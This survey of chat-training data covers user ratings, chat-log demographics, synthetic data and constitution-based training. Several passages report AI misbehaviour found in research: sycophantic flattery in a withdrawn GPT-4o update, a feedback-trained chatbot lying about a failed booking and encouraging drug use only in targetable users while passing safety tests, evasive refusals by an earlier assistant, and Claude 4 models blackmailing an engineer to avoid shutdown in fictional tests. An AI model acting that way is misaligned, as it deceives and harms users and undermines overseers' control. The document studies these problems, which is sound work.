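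Ratings can also come too early to reflect a reply's effects. Bad advice about a relationship may feel helpful at first and prove harmful a month later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on users' ratings of replies and had to withdraw it. The update rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

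The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's reinforcement learning adds up many reward signals, each with its own weight. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favors the honest reply. If the main signal gets 60% of the weight and predicted approval gets 40%, the honest reply totals 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favors the flattering reply.

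Testing did not stop the release. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to launch, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning approval.

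OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a version of the update without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

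### Learning whom to manipulate

Months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of repeatedly training a model on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct talk to simulated users, trained it with KTO on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and repeated this until approval stopped rising.

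In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a trip and the booking tool fails. Users can't see the failure and give bad ratings when they hear about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users talk to the chatbot as they would to a therapist about temptations such as drug use. Some reward it for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. The original model had behaved well in both settings, and the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

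The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users while giving the others suitable advice. A model that encouraged drug use in every conversation would lose the approval of the other 98%, but a model that can recognize the 2% can encourage only them and avoid that loss. In the main experiment, the background information described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the therapist, though the result also held without such an obvious clue.

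This makes the problem hard to detect. After training with 2% of such users, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot began discouraging the trip instead, which the filter was worse at recognizing.

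The experiment shows that a model can learn bad behavior even when few users reward it. It can't show how common such users are, because its users were language models instructed to reward bad behavior. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can learn only what pleases them on average. A user's messages, however, give it the information it needs to treat that person differently.

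### How people rated conversations that could harm them

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied real users' conversations with Claude. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: distorting the person's beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgments with the chatbot's, or taking over personal decisions and actions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards.

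Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In these conversations, the chatbot mostly validated what the user already believed, including elaborate theories of persecution, and seldom invented falsehoods.

Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. The researchers then looked at cases where the transcript suggested actual harm. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, but those who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it, gave much lower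 ones.

This is roughly what one would expect if ratings reflect quality only when people can see the result. Someone who has sent the message knows how it went, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know the belief is false. However, the method itself produces part of the contrast, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of harmful actions. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, no one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate replies may differ from those who don't.

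A developer's own reward model may not correct for users' apparent preference for disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting more strongly did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

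### Votes, model judges and user profiles

Comparisons between two replies show more clearly what people prefer, because the alternative is known. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found only a modest preference for agreeable replies across three datasets. The results for each dataset matter more here, because the votes in Chatbot Arena came from people judging replies in their own conversations. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

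| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Low stakes | +12.5% | +7.8% | +1.0% |
| High stakes | +2.9% | +16.3% | +1.8% |

Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement most when the user had wrongly judged another person or a moral question, and favored it more when the stakes were high. HH-RLHF's paid raters favored it less when the stakes were high. Raters for Community Alignment, who were sampled from five countries to capture diverse values, showed almost no preference either way. This pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion that people are worst at penalizing agreement with their own mistakes. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and replies, so the rater's role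 may not fully explain the results.

Replacing users with a model judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. The same researchers, at Meta, had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided correcting the user even on matters of fact. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with 20 such sets of instructions and, separately, with 20 that emphasized the opposite of each value. Training with the original values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The difference is small, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, inappropriate agreement was sometimes higher for the value and sometimes higher for its opposite.

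A chatbot can also become more agreeable without further training if it is given information about the user. The Meta researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a simulated user directly before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's stored memories of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general.

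## Whose views and circumstances each source represents

Chat logs contain conversations only from people who used the chatbot and let its operator keep what they wrote. These people differ from the public in ways that researchers can only partly measure. The hypothetical users in model-written requests may also differ from the public in such ways.

### The people behind WildChat

WildChat records where its users were and what language they wrote in, but almost nothing else about them. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) located the users of the first large release by IP address in *WildChat*. The United States had 21.6% of users, Russia 15.6%, China 10.0% and Hong Kong 4.6%. Britain, Germany and France each had between 3% and 4%, and Japan and Canada just under 2%. India isn't on the published list, so it presumably had fewer users than Canada. The Russian and Chinese shares are probably large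 because the project gave users free access to ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in either country.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the languages of several datasets, by share of turns.

| Dataset | English | Chinese | Russian | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 22.1% |
| OpenAssistant | 56.0% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 29.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.8% |
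| ShareGPT | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

Alpaca has only English. WildChat's advantage disappears if a developer trains on its English conversations alone, as Bhatia and colleagues did.

The chatbot required no account, so nobody knows the users' ages, genders, incomes or occupations. Zhao and colleagues suspect that most had some connection to the IT community, because Hugging Face hosted the chatbot, and that others came from Reddit communities where people had posted the link. They also think anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that required registration. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, add that a free service may have drawn people with low incomes. These guesses are reasonable, but the data can't confirm them.

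### How a few heavy users dominate

Gupta and colleagues classified 34% of the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat's first release as requests for fiction, a category that includes role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Two percent of the users who asked for fiction had more than 80% of these conversations. If the researchers' estimate of about 10,000 such users is right, roughly 200 people account for over a quarter of the English conversations. One user had more than 30 conversations about a story in which a news editor named Meredith Lexington travels back to 1994. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%.

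In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern. Story writing was the most common task in their random sample of WildChat, but explanation became the most common when they kept only one conversation per IP address and removed prompts with identical openings.

WildChat's remaining users still aren't typical after the heaviest users are removed. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with a random sample of people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. The table covers only light users, who were active on ten days or fewer.

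| Subject of conversation | WildChat, light users | Bing Copilot, light users |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Shopping | 0.6% | 1.7% |

WildChat's users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Some of the difference between WildChat and Copilot must come from the products, since people bring travel and shopping questions to a chatbot attached to a search engine. Even so, a model trained on WildChat is trained on a lot of fiction and code and very few conversations about travel.

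### A comparison with ChatGPT's users

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers ChatGPT's consumer product up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The study used 1.5 million conversations from consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The researchers inferred gender from first names. Roughly 80% of weekly users had typically male names in early 2023, the Harvard Gazette (2025) reports. The gap has since narrowed sharply, and use has grown faster in lower-income countries. In an analysis that excluded minors, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages.

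The early logs in WildChat, ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M date from 2023, so a developer who trains on them today is training on the requests of early adopters. These users were probably mostly men, and where the chatbots were hosted may also have affected who used them.

In a separate study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) looked at countries that WildChat barely covers. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. Men made up 65.9% of the sample, ranging from 44.7% in Brazil to 77.2% in India. It was a convenience sample from Clickworker, a site for paid online micro-work, so it describes digitally skilled people willing to sell their chat histories, not the population of any country.

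In each country, 55% to 64% of conversations were personal rather than for work or coursework. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, and health was the largest in India and Brazil. Current affairs ranked second in Nigeria. Religion was a major theme in Nigeria and Pakistan but not in India or Brazil. Only two gaps between men and women in purpose or topic remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons: Indian women had more coursework conversations than Indian men, and Brazilian men had more conversations about programming than Brazilian women.

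The study also suggests that filtering by language removes some kinds of conversation more than others. In India, 88.6% of conversations in which the user wanted a task done were in English, compared with 68.7% of those in which the user shared feelings or reflections. An English-only filter would therefore discard about 11% of the task conversations and 31% of the personal ones, which seem more likely to reveal what people value.

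### Selection by consent

A group's share of a chat log depends on more than its size. If $N_g$ is the number of people in group $g$, $u_g$ the fraction who use the chatbot, $c_g$ the fraction of those who consent, and $k_g$ the average number of conversations per person, then

$$\text{share}_g=\frac{N_g\,u_g\,c_g\,k_g}{\sum_h N_h\,u_h\,c_h\,k_h}$$

Suppose two groups are equally large, but people in the first are twice as likely to use the chatbot, 1.5 times as likely to consent, and have twice as many conversations each. The first group then supplies six times as many conversations as the second, or 86% of the log, although none of the three differences is extreme.

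WildChat's users had to consent twice, the second time specifically to publication. Even so, Mireshghallah and colleagues detected names, organizations or other identifying details in over 70% of the conversations they sampled, although some of the names may be fictional. They also found other sensitive topics, such as drug use, in almost 15%. Many users evidently didn't mind publication or didn't realize what they had agreed to. ShareGPT, where users chose which conversations to post, has far more explanation, fact-finding and coding than WildChat.

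AI companies have much larger logs of their own, and most rely on default settings. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says the company may train on chats from Free, Plus and Pro accounts unless the user turns a setting off. It excludes business, education and API accounts by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company uses consumer chats if the user allows it, as well as conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic's log of policy changes shows that it introduced this policy in autumn 2025. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), Google said in July 2026 that it would also train by default on photos and other material people upload through Search, with an opt-out.

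The available surveys of other large developers' policies are older. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) listed DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu as training on user inputs by default in July 2025. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six US developers it examined used chats by default, some without offering an opt-out. The six include Anthropic, which describes the same arrangement as a choice. Both descriptions can be accurate if the option is already switched on when the company asks users. Stanford Report (2025) notes that some of the six keep the data indefinitely.

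Chat logs that companies collect from users who haven't opted out include many people who would never have sought out WildChat, so these logs probably represent the general public better. They leave out most work done on company accounts, and outsiders can't check their makeup because the companies don't publish them.

### How skew enters synthetic data

A small group of computer scientists, Wang and colleagues and their labmates, wrote the seed tasks behind Alpaca. Zhao and colleagues counted an average of 20 tokens per prompt in Alpaca and 296 in WildChat. Alpaca's short prompts leave little room for details about the person asking.

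Magpie has no seed tasks, so its imaginary users come entirely from the generating model's defaults. Even a model that has learned the true proportions of different users can misrepresent them when it writes. Developers often sample text at a temperature $\tau$ below 1, which favors likely outputs. If a model would choose user type $g$ with probability $p_g$ at a temperature of 1, and a single token settles the choice, its probability becomes

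$$q_g=\frac{p_g^{1/\tau}}{\sum_h p_h^{1/\tau}}$$

If a model has learned that 70% of a certain kind of request comes from students and 30% from retired people, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the students' share of the synthetic requests to 84%. This temperature squares each probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1, so the students' share becomes $0.7^2/(0.7^2+0.3^2) = 0.49/0.58 \approx 0.84$.

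Chat training also seems to narrow a model's answers, whatever the sampling temperature. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current instruction tuning reduces the variety of a model's answers to questions with many valid answers and makes them match the distribution of human responses less closely. Pretrained models match it better but follow instructions poorly. Magpie generates its data with a chat model, so that data is probably narrower too.

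Developers often use invented personas to add variety to synthetic data. Persona Hub, a widely used collection from 2024, contains personas that a model generated from web pages by predicting who might write or read each one. People who seldom appear on the web are therefore likely to be scarce in the collection.

A persona set can also have the correct numbers of men, women, Texans and retired people and still be skewed by the opinions and other details that a model invents. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from census data on US residents and had models fill in varying amounts of each person's life and outlook. They simulated how these personas would vote. The more the models had invented, the further the simulated electorate moved towards the Democrats.

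This research measured personas built for simulated surveys, not for fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have counted the ages, genders or countries implied by the prompts in Alpaca or Magpie.

### Is generated text more uniform than human text?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models tend to give the same few answers to open-ended requests, even when the models come from different companies. They took 100 such requests from WildChat, had each of 25 models answer each request 50 times, and compared the answers using embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

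Jiang and colleagues' study has no human answers for comparison, which Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, consider a serious gap. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as their baseline, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% for all pairs of answers to the same request, using a sampling method meant to increase variety, so an excess remains but is much smaller than it first appeared.

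Schaeffer and colleagues also labeled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers they had from the original study and 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models. The answers are very concentrated, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Without human answers to the same request, it is unclear whether the models narrowed the range of human comparisons or reproduced it accurately.

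There is good evidence that model-written replies are repetitive, but weaker evidence that they are more repetitive than people's. A model also wrote the replies in chat logs, so they have the same problem, and chat logs and synthetic data should differ mainly in their prompts. To compare prompts, Zhao and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 7B on the opening prompts of various datasets and measured how well each copy predicted the prompts in the other datasets. The copy trained on WildChat predicted OpenAssistant's and ShareGPT's prompts better than every copy except the one trained on the dataset being predicted, and it came close to the best score on Alpaca's. WildChat's prompts seem to cover most of what the smaller datasets contain, though its size may partly explain this.

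### Does skew in the data become skew in the model?

A model trained mostly on some people's requests might serve other people worse. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after chat training. The training improved performance in several languages, even though most of the data was in English. But it helped more with US English than with Indian or Nigerian English, which widened the gap between dialects. This is the best evidence that chat training can make models serve some groups better than others, although the study did not compare real prompts with synthetic ones.

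Finished chatbots may also respond differently depending on information about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added short user biographies to factual questions. Three leading models of the time answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or poor English, and the drop was largest for users with both. Claude 3 Opus also refused these users more often. Nobody traced these differences to a particular dataset, and the rarity of such users in the training data is only one possible cause.

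A second possible effect is on what the model assumes about the user. Someone who asks for "ECE" project ideas might teach early childhood education or study electrical and computer engineering. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, varied only the user's name, and in one example ChatGPT chose the first meaning for a woman's name and the second for a man's. Such harmful stereotypes appeared in about one in a thousand cases overall, but were more common in older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the main responding model in WildChat's first release. The experiment doesn't show what a model assumes when it has no name to go on, which is probably when a skewed set of prompts would matter most.

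The third effect is that a model's opinions may be closer to those of some groups than others. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established the standard way to measure this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. For a model's answer distribution $D_m$ and a group's distribution $D_g$ over $N$ ordered options, the similarity on one question is

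$$1-\frac{W(D_m,D_g)}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the least total distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of the OpenAI models trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One of these models, text-davinci-003, wrote the replies in Alpaca. It put more than 99% of its probability on approval of Joe Biden, when the public was divided. Alpaca's replies may have passed on some of these leanings, but Bhatia and colleagues found only a weak and uneven shift in the models they trained on Alpaca.

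WildChat's neutral replies don't represent a divided public. Suppose 50% of a group support a policy, 10% are neutral and 40% oppose it. If a model always answers "neutral", 90% of the probability must move one step to match the group, so $W=0.9$. If it always answers "support", 10% must move one step and 40% two, so $W$ is again 0.9 and the score is 0.55 in both cases. A neutral chatbot may still be the better choice, but not because its answers resemble people's.

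No published study has trained the same base model separately on a chat log and on a synthetic set and then compared the resulting models' dialects, assumptions about users, or closeness to different groups. The models that Bhatia and colleagues trained would be convenient starting points for this comparison.

### What reweighting can and cannot correct

A developer who knows who wrote the prompts can give some people's conversations more weight. Suppose Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample were training data and men and women should count equally. Each group's weight is its target share divided by its actual share:

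$$w_{\text{men}}=\frac{0.5}{0.659}\approx0.76,\qquad w_{\text{women}}=\frac{0.5}{0.341}\approx1.47$$

Unequal weights make a sample less informative, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1}{0.659\times0.76^2+0.341\times1.47^2}\approx0.90$$

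Weighting the 1,252 people to balance gender reduces the effective sample size only slightly, to about 1,125. The reduction is larger when a small group is weighted up. Raising a group from 1% of the sample to 10% gives each member a weight of 10 and cuts the effective size to 55% of the original. It also relies on a handful of people to represent everyone like them.

Balancing would change the prompts only slightly in India, where coursework makes up 26% of women's conversations and 18% of men's. If everyone had the same number of conversations, weighting women and men equally would raise coursework's overall share from about 20% to 22%.

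The replies change even less. During SFT the weights enter the loss like this:

$$-\sum_i w_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Each weight multiplies the loss on a reply $y_i$ that a chatbot wrote, so giving women's prompts more weight trains the model more on what the chatbot told women, not on what women think. Suppose the chatbot's replies on a disputed topic are neutral 90% of the time to men and 80% of the time to women. Weighting men and women equally lowers the neutral share from 86.6% to 85%. If the chatbot's replies to men and women have the same mix of stances, balancing doesn't change that mix, however much the users' own views differ.

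WildChat's developers don't know their users' genders, so researchers can't make this correction there. They can weight by country or language, or limit the number of conversations per IP address. The limit is probably the most useful, because so much of the dataset comes from a few fiction writers.

### When chatbots shape their next users

Chatbots may gradually change what people ask and how they ask it, which reweighting doesn't account for. If a company trains on the new conversations, its next model learns partly from people whom the last one influenced. Over several rounds, this could narrow the range of requests, phrasings and opinions in the logs.

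Some evidence suggests that users settle into habits of phrasing. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users and separated the content of their requests from the stock phrasing around it. Users settled on their phrasing within a handful of sessions and kept reusing it for very different tasks, but began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues make no causal claims, and people could form such habits without copying anything from the chatbot.

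Evidence on whether people use chatbots for a narrower or wider range of tasks over time is mixed. In Hicke and Tomlinson's study, the number of kinds of task and subject that Copilot users brought to the chatbot fell by 10% to 30% over six months. Light and moderate WildChat users widened their range. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample, the share of conversations in which people expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between each user's first three active months and their last three, and it rose for 81% of users. Users can evidently keep the same phrasing while talking about new things.

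The strongest evidence for narrowing comes from experiments on writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some people could see story ideas from a model before writing a short story. Readers rated their stories as more creative than those people wrote alone, but the stories were also more alike. The experiment makes a direct comparison with unassisted people, but it covers one short task and not the prompts people send to chatbots.

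Model-written text is also getting into data that is supposed to be written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced human answers but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that a model had written most of them.

Whether the loop narrows opinion depends largely on how much of their opinion people take from chatbots. Suppose 60% of people would hold some view without chatbots, and a chatbot trained on their conversations exaggerates the majority, as in the temperature example at $\tau=0.5$. It would then express the view 69% of the time. If people take 20% of their opinion from the chatbot and form the rest independently, repeated rounds of training raise the share of people who hold the view to only 63%, where it stays. If they take 80% from the chatbot, the share climbs to 91%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much chatbots actually influence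 opinion over several generations of models. Developers can also weaken the loop by replacing the logged replies, adding text from people who don't use chatbots, or training the chatbot to stay neutral on the question.

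## Writing synthetic data to teach chosen values

Alpaca's values came from text-davinci-003's answers rather than from anyone's choice. A developer can instead write down the values a chatbot should have and generate training data that expresses them.

Most versions of this work in the same way. A teacher model $\pi_T$ reads a written specification $c$ together with a prompt $x$, and writes a reply $y$ that follows the specification. The developer then deletes the specification and trains another model, the student, on the prompt and reply alone:

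$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,\,c)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss. It is lowest when the student answers each prompt as the teacher would with the specification in its prompt, so the student learns to follow the specification without being given it. $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts, which can come from real users or from a model.

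### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic developed an early form of this method in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests without being evasive, and to do so without human labels for harm. Their specification, which they called a constitution, had 16 short principles. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it would assist with almost anything.

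1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. Guided by a randomly chosen principle, the model criticizes its own reply. In the example, it objects that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy.
3. The model rewrites the reply to remove the problem.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new principle each time, until there are four revisions.
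5. The researchers discard the critiques and fine-tune a base model on the prompts and revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised nearly as well without them.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a model replaced the human raters for harm. The model received two replies and a principle, and the probability it gave to each reply became the training label for a reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

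Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused to discuss controversial questions because its raters had rewarded evasive replies. With too much training, however, the new model responded to hostile prompts by telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Developers can edit a sentence in the specification and regenerate the replies, which is a practical advantage over using a chat log.

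People had written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harm, and a model generated another 140,335 from examples. People wrote about 23% of these prompts, which makes the dataset an early, partial case of hybrid data. Bai and colleagues did not test whether the human prompts taught the principles better than the generated ones.

### Open Character Training

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their full methods for shaping a chatbot's character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed an open method in *Open Character Training* and applied it to finished chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained a separate version of each model for each of 11 personas, including "loving", "sarcastic", "flourishing" (which puts humanity's wellbeing first) and a deliberately "misaligned" saboteur.

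Each persona starts from a handwritten constitution of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers wrote several prompts to test each statement and used Llama 3.3 70B to expand these into a more varied list. They also added the prompts from LIMA, a small instruction dataset written mostly by people.

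GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher, answered every prompt with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answered the same prompts without it. DPO then treated the teacher's reply as preferred and the student's as rejected. DPO alone widens the gap in probability between the two replies, and can do so while making both less likely. The researchers therefore added an SFT loss on the teacher's reply, with a weight of 0.1, which keeps that reply probable, and a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

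In the next stage, called introspection, the partly trained student wrote its own data. It answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, including a request for a Wikipedia-style biography covering its beliefs and values. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts was meant to teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

To measure the change, Maiya and colleagues told a model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without revealing which it had chosen. The model then answered a real prompt from WildChat, and a judge guessed the trait. They repeated this 25,000 times for each model and persona and turned the choices into a ranking of about 150 traits. The "loving" constitution raised gentle traits in the ranking and lowered arrogant ones, although it didn't mention the arrogant ones.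 The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" persona.

The table shows some of the other results. In the first test, the original model wrote the opening reply, and the trained model continued after the user asked to hear more. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the continuation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can be at most 1.

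| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona identified, DPO only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona identified, with introspection (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Judged more coherent than a prompted persona | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| TruthfulQA, original model | 45.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| TruthfulQA, "loving" | 45.4% | 47.4% | 46.6% |
| TruthfulQA, "flourishing" | 42.9% | 47.9% | 44.5% |
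| MMLU, original model | 67.4% | 74.1% | 60.6% |
| MMLU, "loving" | 65.3% | 74.4% | 59.2% |

The models kept their trained characters even when told to drop any role-play and answer naturally. The same instructions often made models abandon personas set by a system prompt alone.

In Maiya and colleagues' results, both benevolent personas lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score by about seven points, several times the margin of error, but raised Gemma's slightly. The drop in Qwen doesn't quite fit their claim that only the misaligned persona notably reduced general ability.

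The experiments give more evidence about manner than about stances. In the paper's example, a user asked where to buy steroids, and all the personas declined, each in its own style. Maiya and colleagues did not measure the trained models' positions on disputed topics or how readily the models gave in to mistaken users. GLM 4.5 Air was also both the teacher and the judge. They partly acknowledge this circularity when they call for human raters and other judges.

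### How Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution

Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that Claude uses it to create training data: conversations in which the constitution might matter, replies in line with it, and rankings of possible replies.

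Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe part of this work in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried to correct this with different kinds of SFT data and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
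|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, keeping only replies that behaved well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the teacher told to weigh its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice row is the most interesting because its training data looks nothing like the tests. In that data, the chatbot only advises a user who has a dilemma, while in the tests the chatbot has the dilemma itself and can act on it. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost stopped blackmailing but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

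To make the advice data, the researchers split the constitution into sections, and Claude generated a difficult situation for each one. Claude drafted and revised the user's message, then wrote a reply, following instructions to adhere to the constitution. Finally, it reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply. Skipping the prompt revision raised misbehavior only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, so the data hardly worked without this step. This agrees with the evidence from chat logs that replies matter more than prompts, although revising a generated prompt is a much smaller change than replacing it with a real one.

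Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model should learn why an action is right, not only see examples of right actions. The results fit that conclusion, but the rewritten replies may also have been better in other ways.

The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which is encouraging because in OLMo 3, DPO undid some of the safety that SFT had taught. But the reinforcement learning in this experiment also trained the model to be harmless, so the result doesn't show whether the values would last through training that worked against them.

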